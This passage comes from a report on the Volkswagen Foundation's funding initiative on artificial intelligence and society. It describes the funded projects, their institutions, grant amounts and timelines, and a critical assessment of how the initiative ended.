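The University of Mannheim's *Consequences of Artificial Intelligence for Urban Societies* lists open government data, digital traces and other sources as the project's data, and the foundation's record adds the team's own surveys. *CAIUS*, a page by the Mannheim Centre for European Social Research (MZES), lists the applications as resource allocation and service pricing.

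The team also wanted to use the simulations to train better systems. LMU Munich's *CAIUS* describes combining the simulated city with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from the rewards it receives. The system would learn to take account of its social consequences within set limits of fairness. The plan's weak point is the simulation, because a program trained in a model city learns how the model's residents behave, and surveys can only partly show how real residents would respond to a system that does not exist yet.

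Ruben Bach, one of the investigators, said in the University of Mannheim's *Smart Cities* that the term "smart cities" might still be "more a buzzword than anything else" and noted that cities compete for places in a national ranking. CAIUS received the second-largest recorded amount of the round, 40 percent above the announced 1.5 million euros.

### Manipulation and hostility online

Three of the eight projects dealt with online platforms. The one on individual autonomy started from the observation that platforms have an immense amount of data about their users, who know little about these data or how algorithms use them to select content. This imbalance makes manipulation easier. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, its Center for Adaptive Rationality worked with colleagues in Bristol and at Northeastern University on how misinformation manipulates users and how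 a transparent "information architecture" could counter it.

This approach leaves the decision with users, who may not notice or use the additional information. In the first round, preliminary studies for IMPACT had found that some people would rather not know what data a health app stored about them.

DeLab's researchers planned a virtual moderator that would recognise when a discussion was turning destructive and try to calm it down. Valentin Gold, a social scientist in Göttingen, said that the current approach to insults and hate messages is only to delete them. The moderator would work in English, German and Polish and choose among several strategies, which the researchers intended to test in laboratory experiments before using it in real debates.

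The Volkswagen Foundation's *Deliberation Laboratory (DeLab)* record particularly emphasizes matters of identity, where users attack each other without regard for cultural differences. These differences make the moderator's task harder, since a remark that is rude in one culture may be ordinary bluntness in another. A moderator that misjudges the tone could annoy people and make the argument worse.

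Bots Building Bridges had a similar aim, with an emphasis on political debate. It grew out of a Planning Grant, *Unbiased Bots That Build Bridges (U3B)*, which provided 149,700 euros from May 2019 to April 2020. At least four of the eight projects therefore had a Planning Grant first: this one, EIS, AI FORA and CAIUS. The Bielefeld team was only two months into its planning phase when outlines were due.

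The team's plans seem to have become more modest. The planning title described the bots as "unbiased", while the full title in the Volkswagen Foundation's *Bots Building Bridges (3B)* record refers to theoretical, empirical and technological "foundations" for systems that monitor and support political deliberation. The same record lists manipulation by social bots among the problems of online debate, so anyone who wants to improve such debates with a bot has to convince users that it won't manipulate them.

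COURAGE, a project to build a "social media companion" for teenagers, resembles these three but almost certainly belongs to the first round. The Volkswagen Foundation's *COURAGE* record gives a start date of May 2019, the same as for IMPACT and RethiCare, and its project number falls among those of the 2019 Planning Grants. The foundation's announcements for the first and third rounds omit it. It is probably the sixth Full Grant of 2018, which would make it the missing 21st project.

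COURAGE received 1,778,872 euros according to the records, for work until September 2023, which is more than the rounded sums for 2018 had suggested. Including COURAGE, the 14 Full Grants of the first two rounds total 23.3 million euros in the records. Another 9.8 million was announced for the third round. That leaves only 2.8 million of the official 35.9 million for 48 Planning Grants and workshops, or less than 60,000 euros each. Most known Planning Grants received more than twice as much, so the official total evidently leaves out some of the later increases.

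Sabrina Eimler of Hochschule Ruhr West in Bottrop led COURAGE, with research groups in Duisburg, Regensburg, Barcelona, Milan and Palermo. Lenzen reports in *Virtual companions through digital worlds* that the researchers soon gave up their original idea of a chatbot for mobile phones because they could not say exactly when a conversation had become critical enough for a person to step in.

They developed workshops for school classes instead. A virtual companion called Tutxi asks pupils how they are, gives them simple tasks and shows them invented social media posts about cyberbullying. A programme for older pupils uses fake advertisements, such as one for a shampoo suited to "normal and even frizzy hair", to show how language can mark some people as outsiders. The researchers wrote Tutxi's answers in advance rather than using AI because, as Eimler said, they could not risk an AI saying something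 that might traumatise the young people.

The empathy training alone involved more than 330 pupils aged 11 to 17 in Germany, Spain, Italy and Brazil. Pupils in Italy scored significantly better on empathy than those in Germany, but this difference does not show whether the training works.

The researchers used quizzes and a control group to test, for example, whether pupils who had worked with Tutxi were better at recognising racism in posts. Eimler reported that this had "not been confirmed so far". One possible reason is that the school had announced the topic beforehand, so the control group was already alert to it. This may have hidden a real effect, or there may have been no effect. A control group that did not know the topic would help to settle the question.

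In the foundation's retrospective, the funding officer Ulrike Bischler called the companion "enormously valuable for educational work" and said it helps young people recognise fake news and AI-generated content. The quiz on racism is a reason to ask for evidence of this, though it tested a different skill and so does not contradict her claim. Teachers did want more visits than the researchers had time for. Eimler hoped that educational publishers would turn the prototypes into apps for schools.

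### Robots that explore like children

The curiosity project received 2,175,563 euros, the largest recorded amount of the round. Its researchers argued that children are probably the only known system that reliably becomes intelligent through playful exploration, and they wanted to build machines that do the same. According to the Volkswagen Foundation's *Towards a science of curiosity* record, they planned to watch children during free play, work out the algorithms behind their exploration and use those algorithms in robots.

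The middle step is the difficult one because reinforcement learning depends on rewards, and children at play often have none. The University of Tübingen's *The Science of Curiosity* defines curiosity as the ability to explore environments without rewards. To program it, the researchers first had to describe mathematically what makes one unexplored thing more interesting than another. A robot that explores well would show that their description works, but not that children's minds work the same way.

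Of the three Max Planck institutes, the one in Berlin studies how children explore, through its iSearch group, and the two in Tübingen work on machines. Max Planck Neuroscience's *Research team receives 1.5 million euros to develop algorithms that learn* names the Tübingen partners as the institutes for Intelligent Systems and for Biological Cybernetics.

The project is an unusual choice for this initiative because the call rules excluded further development of AI without a study of its effects on society, and the public summaries are mostly about children and robots. The project's connection with society is clearer in a later grant for a travelling exhibition, which ran from January 2023 to December 2024. The Volkswagen Foundation's *Curiosity Research Exhibition on Wheels* record links the research to tools and learning environments that support children in and outside the classroom. The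 exhibition has its own project number, so it probably does not explain why the main grant grew by almost 700,000 euros.

### Planning Grants that began in 2020

The foundation approved 17 Planning Grants for the July 2019 deadline. Two of them prepared projects for the third round: "How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science?" and ML2MT, on what people can learn from machines. Three other Planning Grants from 2020 can be identified, but none is known to have led to a Full Grant.

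The philosophical project, *Artificial Intelligence and its Integration into the World of Human Meaning*, challenged a common picture of AI as something that perceives and understands by itself, or at least simulates doing so. The applicants proposed to treat AI as part of the human world, where it changes how people experience and understand things. The Volkswagen Foundation's record describes a combination of information theory and philosophical reflection.

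One grant funded a twelve-month project on the roles of people who work with medical technology. New devices may improve treatment, but they also change what professionals have to do and how they communicate. The visible part of the Volkswagen Foundation record does not show the type of grant, but the amount and length fit a Planning Grant. The third grant, SKAIL, funded a nine-month project on skills and labour.

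| Planning Grant | Start and end | Recorded amount (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence and its Integration into the World of Human Meaning and Experience | Apr 2020 – Mar 2021 | 129,500 |
| AI in medical technology and changing roles (project number 0066025; probable Planning Grant) | June 2020 – May 2021 | 150,000 |
| SKAIL | nine months, from 2020 | 122,000 |

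## Third round: seven Full Grants and the end of the initiative

The Volkswagen Foundation announced the initiative's last seven Full Grants, totaling 9.8 million euros, on 8 December 2021. The dates and recorded amounts in the table come from the project records. A dash means the names or the announced amount are unknown.

| Project | Institutions | Principal investigators | Start and end | Announced (million euros) | Recorded (euros) |
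|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design (HfG); University of Kassel; Durham University; University of Cambridge; University of California, Santa Barbara | Matteo Pasquinelli (lead), Leonardo Impett, Noura Al Moubayed, Claude Draude, Fabian Offert | July 2022 – Dec 2025 | 1.4 | 1,283,800 |
| AnonymPrevent | Charité, Berlin; a partner in Magdeburg | – | Dec 2021 – Mar 2026 | – | 1,393,200 |
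| From Machine Learning to Machine Teaching (ML2MT) | Goethe University Frankfurt and its hospital; DIPF; SAFE; a partner in Darmstadt | Lead not known; researchers include Oliver Hinz, Hendrik Drachsler, Kristian Kersting, Loriana Pelizzon | Apr 2022 – July 2027 | – | 1,397,745 |
| How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science? | University of Bonn; University of Vienna; Karlsruhe Institute of Technology | Jens Schröter, Anna Echterhölter, Andreas Sudmann, Alexander Waibel | Apr 2022 – Aug 2026 | 1.4 | 1,411,700 |
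| STEAM | Leibniz Institute for Media Research; University of Hamburg | – | June 2022 – Dec 2025 | – | 1,422,200 |
| The Answering Machine | TU Dresden; University of Stuttgart; University of Tübingen; Zurich University of the Arts | Stefan Scherbaum, Jonas Kuhn, Susanne Marschall, Gunter Lösel | June 2022 – Oct 2026 | 1.3 | 1,363,000 |
| Towards Responsible AI in Local Journalism | LMU Munich; Macromedia University of Applied Sciences; University of Amsterdam; VU Amsterdam; University of Stavanger | Neil Thurman (lead) | Jan 2022 – July 2026 | 1.4 | 1,668,300 |

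The recorded amounts add up to 9.94 million euros, about 1 percent more than the foundation announced, compared with 9 percent more in the first round and 16 percent in the second. The local journalism project is the only one of the seven above the ceiling of 1.5 million euros. It was planned to last three years but took four years and seven months.

Only AI Forensics and STEAM finished within four years. Going by the end dates, ML2MT is the only project from this round still running in December 2026. DeLab, from the second round, is due to finish at the end of the month, and all other Full Grants have ended.

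Institutional web pages give earlier end dates for two of the projects. *ML2MT*, a page by DIPF, an educational research institute in Frankfurt, gives March 2026 for ML2MT. *The Answering Machine*, a University of Tübingen page, gives June 2026 for the theatre project, four months before the date in the record. These were probably the originally planned end dates. The status labels in the database are less reliable than the dates. In November 2026 the Volkswagen Foundation still listed AnonymPrevent as in progress, although its end date had passed in March.

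### Tools for investigating AI and news platforms

Matteo Pasquinelli, a professor of media philosophy, led AI Forensics, which aimed to give the humanities and social sciences their own tools for examining AI systems that work with images. According to HfG Karlsruhe's *HfG research group KIM receives full funding from the Volkswagen Foundation*, the team planned an open-source toolkit for examining datasets too large to check by hand, the models trained on them, and the applications that use those models.

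It helps to keep these apart when something goes wrong. Suppose a face recognition program keeps confusing two women. The training photographs may include few people who look like them, the model may have learned to rely on something irrelevant, such as the lighting, or a police force may be running the program on blurred camera footage that its developers never had in mind. An investigator who looks only at the model would miss problems with the training photographs or the footage.

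The team planned four investigations to go with the toolkit, covering the production of facial recognition systems, AI in the humanitarian sector, bias-aware design methods, and the role of visual AI in science. For Exposing.ai, a subproject listed on the AI Forensics website, researchers catalogued the datasets behind facial recognition and traced their origins.

The work then spread beyond images to science, where the researchers began with protein folding, the prediction of a protein's three-dimensional shape. AI Forensics' *Interpretability and Accountability of AI Systems in the Sciences* says that people had called it the one "win" for AI research that was not just decorative. The researchers wanted to expose "epistemic failures", where a system misleads scientists, for instance because of biases in a model trained beforehand on other data. The protein models are based on the transformer,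 the type of neural network that also underlies large language models.

Another publication listed on the AI Forensics website deals with language models themselves and presents a method called Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations. Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes a text, and the method breaks them down into parts that people may be able to interpret. Accountability, the word in the project's subtitle, requires more than this. Even if an investigator can tell which parts of a model were active when it produced a harmful answer, somebody still has to decide who is responsible.

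STEAM, short for Socio-Technical Ecosystem Architecture Method, started from a gap in media law. According to the Volkswagen Foundation's *Informing Regulatory Reasoning on Algorithmic Systems in Societal Communication with STEAM*, the law's concepts and instruments do not yet cover the whole chain of news distribution. An article may pass through a publisher, a search engine, a ranking algorithm and a recommendation system, each of which affects how many people read it.

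The Hamburg researchers borrowed a technique from computer science, where architects of large systems map the components and the data that flow between them. They added companies and other actors to the map, along with legal and ethical norms. A regulator could then look for places where the flow of news conflicts with a norm, and for actors that a rule could apply to. The researchers also used horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of future developments.

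The researchers tried the method on Google News and on Parler, an American social network. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research (2026) reported the results on 3 June. The researchers found that both cases challenged existing mechanisms for protecting public communication and said the cases "might hint at problems" that current communication law does not cover. The institute nevertheless concluded that society must "fundamentally rethink" how to keep such communication open and free.

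Two cases and a hint are limited evidence for such a large conclusion. The case studies show that the method can be applied to two very different platforms, but not that a regulator with such a map makes better decisions than one without it. Showing that would require a comparison, for example between two groups of officials working on the same case.

The team later applied the method to regulators. In a 2026 paper, Magdalena Stratmann, Tobias Mast and colleagues mapped the institutions that supervise and enforce the European Union's AI Act. According to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Visualizing Regulatory Ecosystems*, the map is meant to reveal gaps, overlapping responsibilities and opportunities for coordination between the EU and national levels. This may be the more practical use of the method, because the responsibilities are written down in the law, whereas outsiders can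 only partly know how a platform's software works.

### AI as a scientific tool and as a teacher

Jens Schröter's project began with a Planning Grant that the foundation approved in December 2019. The applicants wanted to find international partners and work out their methods. According to the University of Bonn's *How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science?*, they were more interested in how other disciplines use AI as a tool, especially artificial neural networks, than in research on AI itself. They also hoped to find out whether this use differs between countries.

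For the main project, the team looked at more than 100 European research projects that use AI and chose three for close study, according to the Volkswagen Foundation's *How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science?*. They come from film studies, sociology and the geosciences. Each of the four investigators had a different task, which the University of Bonn's *How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science?* (2021) describes:

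- Schröter, a media scholar, examined which AI techniques the three projects use and how those techniques developed historically.
- Andreas Sudmann observed the researchers at work, as an ethnographer would.
- Anna Echterhölter, a historian in Vienna, studied how earlier statisticians chose the categories into which they sorted people.
- Alexander Waibel, a computer scientist in Karlsruhe, developed an AI system to analyse and summarise papers and lectures about the use of AI in research.

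One of the Vienna group's case studies deals with colonial statistics from German Oceania, according to the University of Vienna's *VWS Grant*. It is connected to AI through classification. A colonial official counting people first had to decide which groups existed, and a clustering algorithm, which sorts data into groups by similarity, also depends on somebody's choice of what to measure.

The team's publications include Sudmann, Echterhölter and Schröter (2025), *How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science?*, which is free to read online, and an edited volume, *Beyond Quantity*. *Beyond Quantity* is about subsymbolic AI, meaning systems such as neural networks that do not use explicit rules and symbols. According to the project's *News & Events* page, the editors are interested in how such systems deal with quality as well as quantity, for example with fuzzy or uncertain material.

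Schröter concludes that AI brings science risks and opportunities but no revolution. "The hysteria is quite uncalled for," he told the Volkswagen Foundation. By contrast, a current call for proposals from zukunft.niedersachsen, the foundation's joint programme with Lower Saxony, describes AI as "revolutionising scientific disciplines and the entire process of knowledge production".

The Bonn project had promised to test this claim through detailed case studies. Close observation is a good way to find out whether a sociologist who uses a neural network still relies on older methods. But the team picked its three cases deliberately, so they are not a representative sample, and none is from mathematics or the life sciences. The cases can support Schröter's view of the fields he studied, though a conclusion about science as a whole would need many more.

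ML2MT studies what people can learn from a machine that has become better than they are. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, inspired the project. In the planning phase, the researchers proposed using machine learning to search for patterns that predict an outcome, then confronting experts with the patterns they had not recognised. According to the Volkswagen Foundation's record of that phase, *From Machine Learning to Machine Teaching (ML2MT)*, they thought the contradiction could help people learn.

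According to Goethe University Frankfurt's *ML2MT*, experts in the Full Grant project learn from the machine and use what they have learned to improve it. The researchers study this in medical diagnostics, economic decisions and financial market forecasting. *From Machine Learning to Machine Teaching*, a page by the Frankfurt financial research institute SAFE, lists eight participants.

The second-round healthcare project studied how doctors respond to a program's advice, whereas the test for ML2MT is what a doctor can do once the program is switched off. Suppose a program finds that an unusual combination of two blood values predicts a complication. A doctor who has understood the pattern will spot the next such patient without help. But if the pattern was a coincidence in the training data, the doctor has learned a mistake and may keep making it long after someone has corrected the program.

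Success in the medical case study would not mean that the same kind of teaching works for investors. A disease does not change because doctors have learned to recognise it, but if enough traders learn that a certain pattern comes before a rise in prices, they will buy earlier, and the pattern may disappear.

### Bots on stage and disguised voices

The Answering Machine was about social bots, programs that interact with people as if they were social partners. When the project began, people encountered them mostly as text on social media. Stefan Scherbaum, a psychologist in Dresden, and colleagues wanted to know what happens when people meet a bot face to face. They planned four years of experiments and performances in which actors would interact with bots on a theatre stage. TU Dresden's *Artificial Intelligence on stage* (2021) also announced four public performances, including one in Dresden.

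The researchers planned to vary the conditions between experiments and record how the actors felt, thought and behaved. They wanted to find out when people anthropomorphise a machine, or attribute human characteristics to it. The results would also go into psychological training. In Dresden, Scherbaum's group intended to use behavioural and neuroscientific methods to study what makes a social interaction succeed.

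Scherbaum argued that laboratory studies reduce social interaction too much and that a theatre is a "much more valid setting". The Tübingen team's reason for using a stage was that people can make up for what AI cannot yet do, so the researchers can study a future in which it can.

Both arguments have a weakness. Improvising actors learn to accept whatever their partner offers, so they may treat a clumsy bot as a person more readily than a customer or a patient would. And if people behind the scenes supply the missing abilities, the experiment shows how actors respond to an imagined machine. ChatGPT appeared about half a year after the project started, so the researchers no longer needed a theatre to observe fluent conversation with a real one.

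AnonymPrevent used AI to hide a speaker's identity. The Charité's institute of sexology and sexual medicine in Berlin works to prevent abuse by treating people who are sexually attracted to children and want therapy. Many of them probably fear being recognised. Remote counselling spares them a visit to a clinic, but their voices could still identify them.

According to the Volkswagen Foundation record, the technical aim is to anonymise the patient's voice and manner of speaking while keeping the emotion. A written chat would be simpler and would hide the voice completely, but the therapist would lose the trembling, hesitation and changes of tone that can indicate distress. These are also part of how a person sounds, so the more of them the software removes, the harder the patient is to recognise but the less the therapist can hear.

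Researchers can measure both sides of this trade-off by testing how often a listener or a program identifies the speaker and how well therapists recognise the emotion. Establishing whether anonymity prevents abuse is much harder. Researchers would need to know how many people seek help only because they can remain anonymous and what those people would have done otherwise, and anonymous patients are difficult to follow over time. Ulrike Bischler, the funding officer, said in the Volkswagen Foundation's retrospective that the project had particularly moved her and that experts had praised the foundation's courage in funding it.

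### AI for local newspapers

Neil Thurman's project started from the decline of local news. In LMU Munich's *AI in local journalism*, he mentioned a British news agency that sells automated articles to local media for about one twentieth of what it would cost to have a local journalist write them. Part of this saving may come from selling to many customers at once. It also applies only to stories that a program can write from data, such as local statistics, and does not help a newspaper that wants to send someone to a council meeting.

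For Thurman's team, a responsible tool had to save money, respect professional values and support the role of local media in a democracy. The researchers worked with two German media groups, Rheinische Post and Media Group pd, and with Rijnmond in the Netherlands. According to LMU Munich's *Towards responsible AI in local journalism*, they developed prototypes through design thinking, a method that starts from the needs of future users and tests rough versions early. They also studied which conditions inside newsrooms, between organisations and in society make responsible use possible.

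Portugal, Eder and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in Journalism*, used design thinking to develop a way of choosing topics for migrant communities, because local newspapers face growing scepticism from readers with a migration background as well as falling sales and advertising revenue. A program that picks topics by clicks would tend to overlook these communities because it favours readers who already visit the site.

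The partners had come together in an earlier Munich project on automated news. According to LMU Munich, researchers in that project compared articles written by people, by people and software together, and with a high degree of automation. They kept the genre and underlying data the same so that any difference in readers' reactions would come from the degree of automation.

### Late Planning Grants, workshops and the twenty-first project

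Two of the seven projects are known to have had a Planning Grant. Another Planning Grant, "Value-sensitive AI for Augmenting Local Journalism", is the only one known to have started after 2020.

| Planning Grant | Start and end | Recorded amount (euros) | Full Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Machine Learning to Machine Teaching (ML2MT) | Apr – Dec 2020 | 146,000 | yes |
| How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science? | June 2020 – May 2021 | 135,400 | yes |
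| Value-sensitive AI for Augmenting Local Journalism | June 2021 – Feb 2022 | 137,300 | – |

The applicants behind the late grant saw AI as both beneficial and harmful to local media. The Volkswagen Foundation's *Value-sensitive AI for Augmenting Local Journalism* describes how the advanced AI of large news aggregators and social media companies threatens the business of local publishers. The subject is close to Thurman's, but this grant probably did not fund the preparation of his project, because his project began in January 2022, while the planning phase was still under way. The grant's project number falls among those of grants that began in 2020, so the foundation probably approved them together and the team started late.

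The official total also includes workshops, but their titles are unknown. The events the foundation names, such as the 2019 kick-off symposium, were its own.

No announcement or official list identifies the twenty-first Full Grant. The best candidate is COURAGE, the project on a social media companion for teenagers. Bischler mentioned the companion when the foundation asked her which of the initiative's projects she remembered best, and no other project in the database is known to fit.

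### How the initiative ended

When it announced the third round, the Volkswagen Foundation said it would update the initiative's content in 2022. That October it held a conference in Hanover, "AI and the Future of Societies", but no further round of Full Grants followed. Bischler later said that the deadline had been at the end of 2020, so the initiative had stopped taking applications a year before the foundation promised to update it.

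The closing symposium took place in April 2025, and the foundation published its review in July as an interview with Bischler and the project manager Miriam Reinhart. According to the project records, 13 of the 21 projects were still running in April, including all seven from the third round. The review therefore came too early to include final results from more than half the projects.

Bischler said the initiative had achieved one of its central goals, a community that brings technology and society together. Reinhart reported that the teams particularly valued contacts they made at the foundation's events, which also gave young researchers a platform. She was impressed by "AI in court", a comic from the first-round project on criminal justice about a young American convicted with the help of an AI system. These are the judgments of two people who worked on the programme. The interview includes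 no survey of grant holders or count of later collaborations.

Experts also criticised the initiative, mainly because it was so short. Many wanted longer funding so they could build lasting research structures. Bischler replied that other funders were already active by the time the initiative ended, and that the foundation had helped set their direction.

Her reply is reasonable for a foundation that sees its job as starting new work, but it does not fully answer the critics, who were worried about the teams. A new funder may support the same subject but choose different people, and a group that has spent years learning to work across disciplines can break up between grants. Bischler did not name the other funders or say how many teams had found new funding.

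She also acknowledged that many of the detailed results presented at the symposium were already outdated, because software versions or fields of application had changed so quickly. In her view, the more lasting results were insights into ethical questions, the training of users and methods for working across disciplines. Reinhart pointed to ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, whose effect on society had hardly been foreseeable in 2018.

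The timetable made this worse, because teams in the third round submitted their ideas around the end of 2020 and the first of their projects ended in December 2025. Longer grants of the same kind would have widened the gap. Permanent research groups might have narrowed it, because they could have repeated studies on new systems instead of finishing plans written for old ones.

The foundation still supports research on AI through other programmes. Bischler mentioned a centre for science communication in Tübingen that focuses on AI. In the "Change!" programme, researchers work with partners such as charities and public authorities on topics that include AI in law enforcement, according to the Volkswagen Foundation's *Changing society for the better*. Researchers who want to set up an AI group in Lower Saxony can apply until 28 January 2027. That call is for individual researchers who develop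 or apply AI methods, whereas the initiative required a team and a study of the effects on society.
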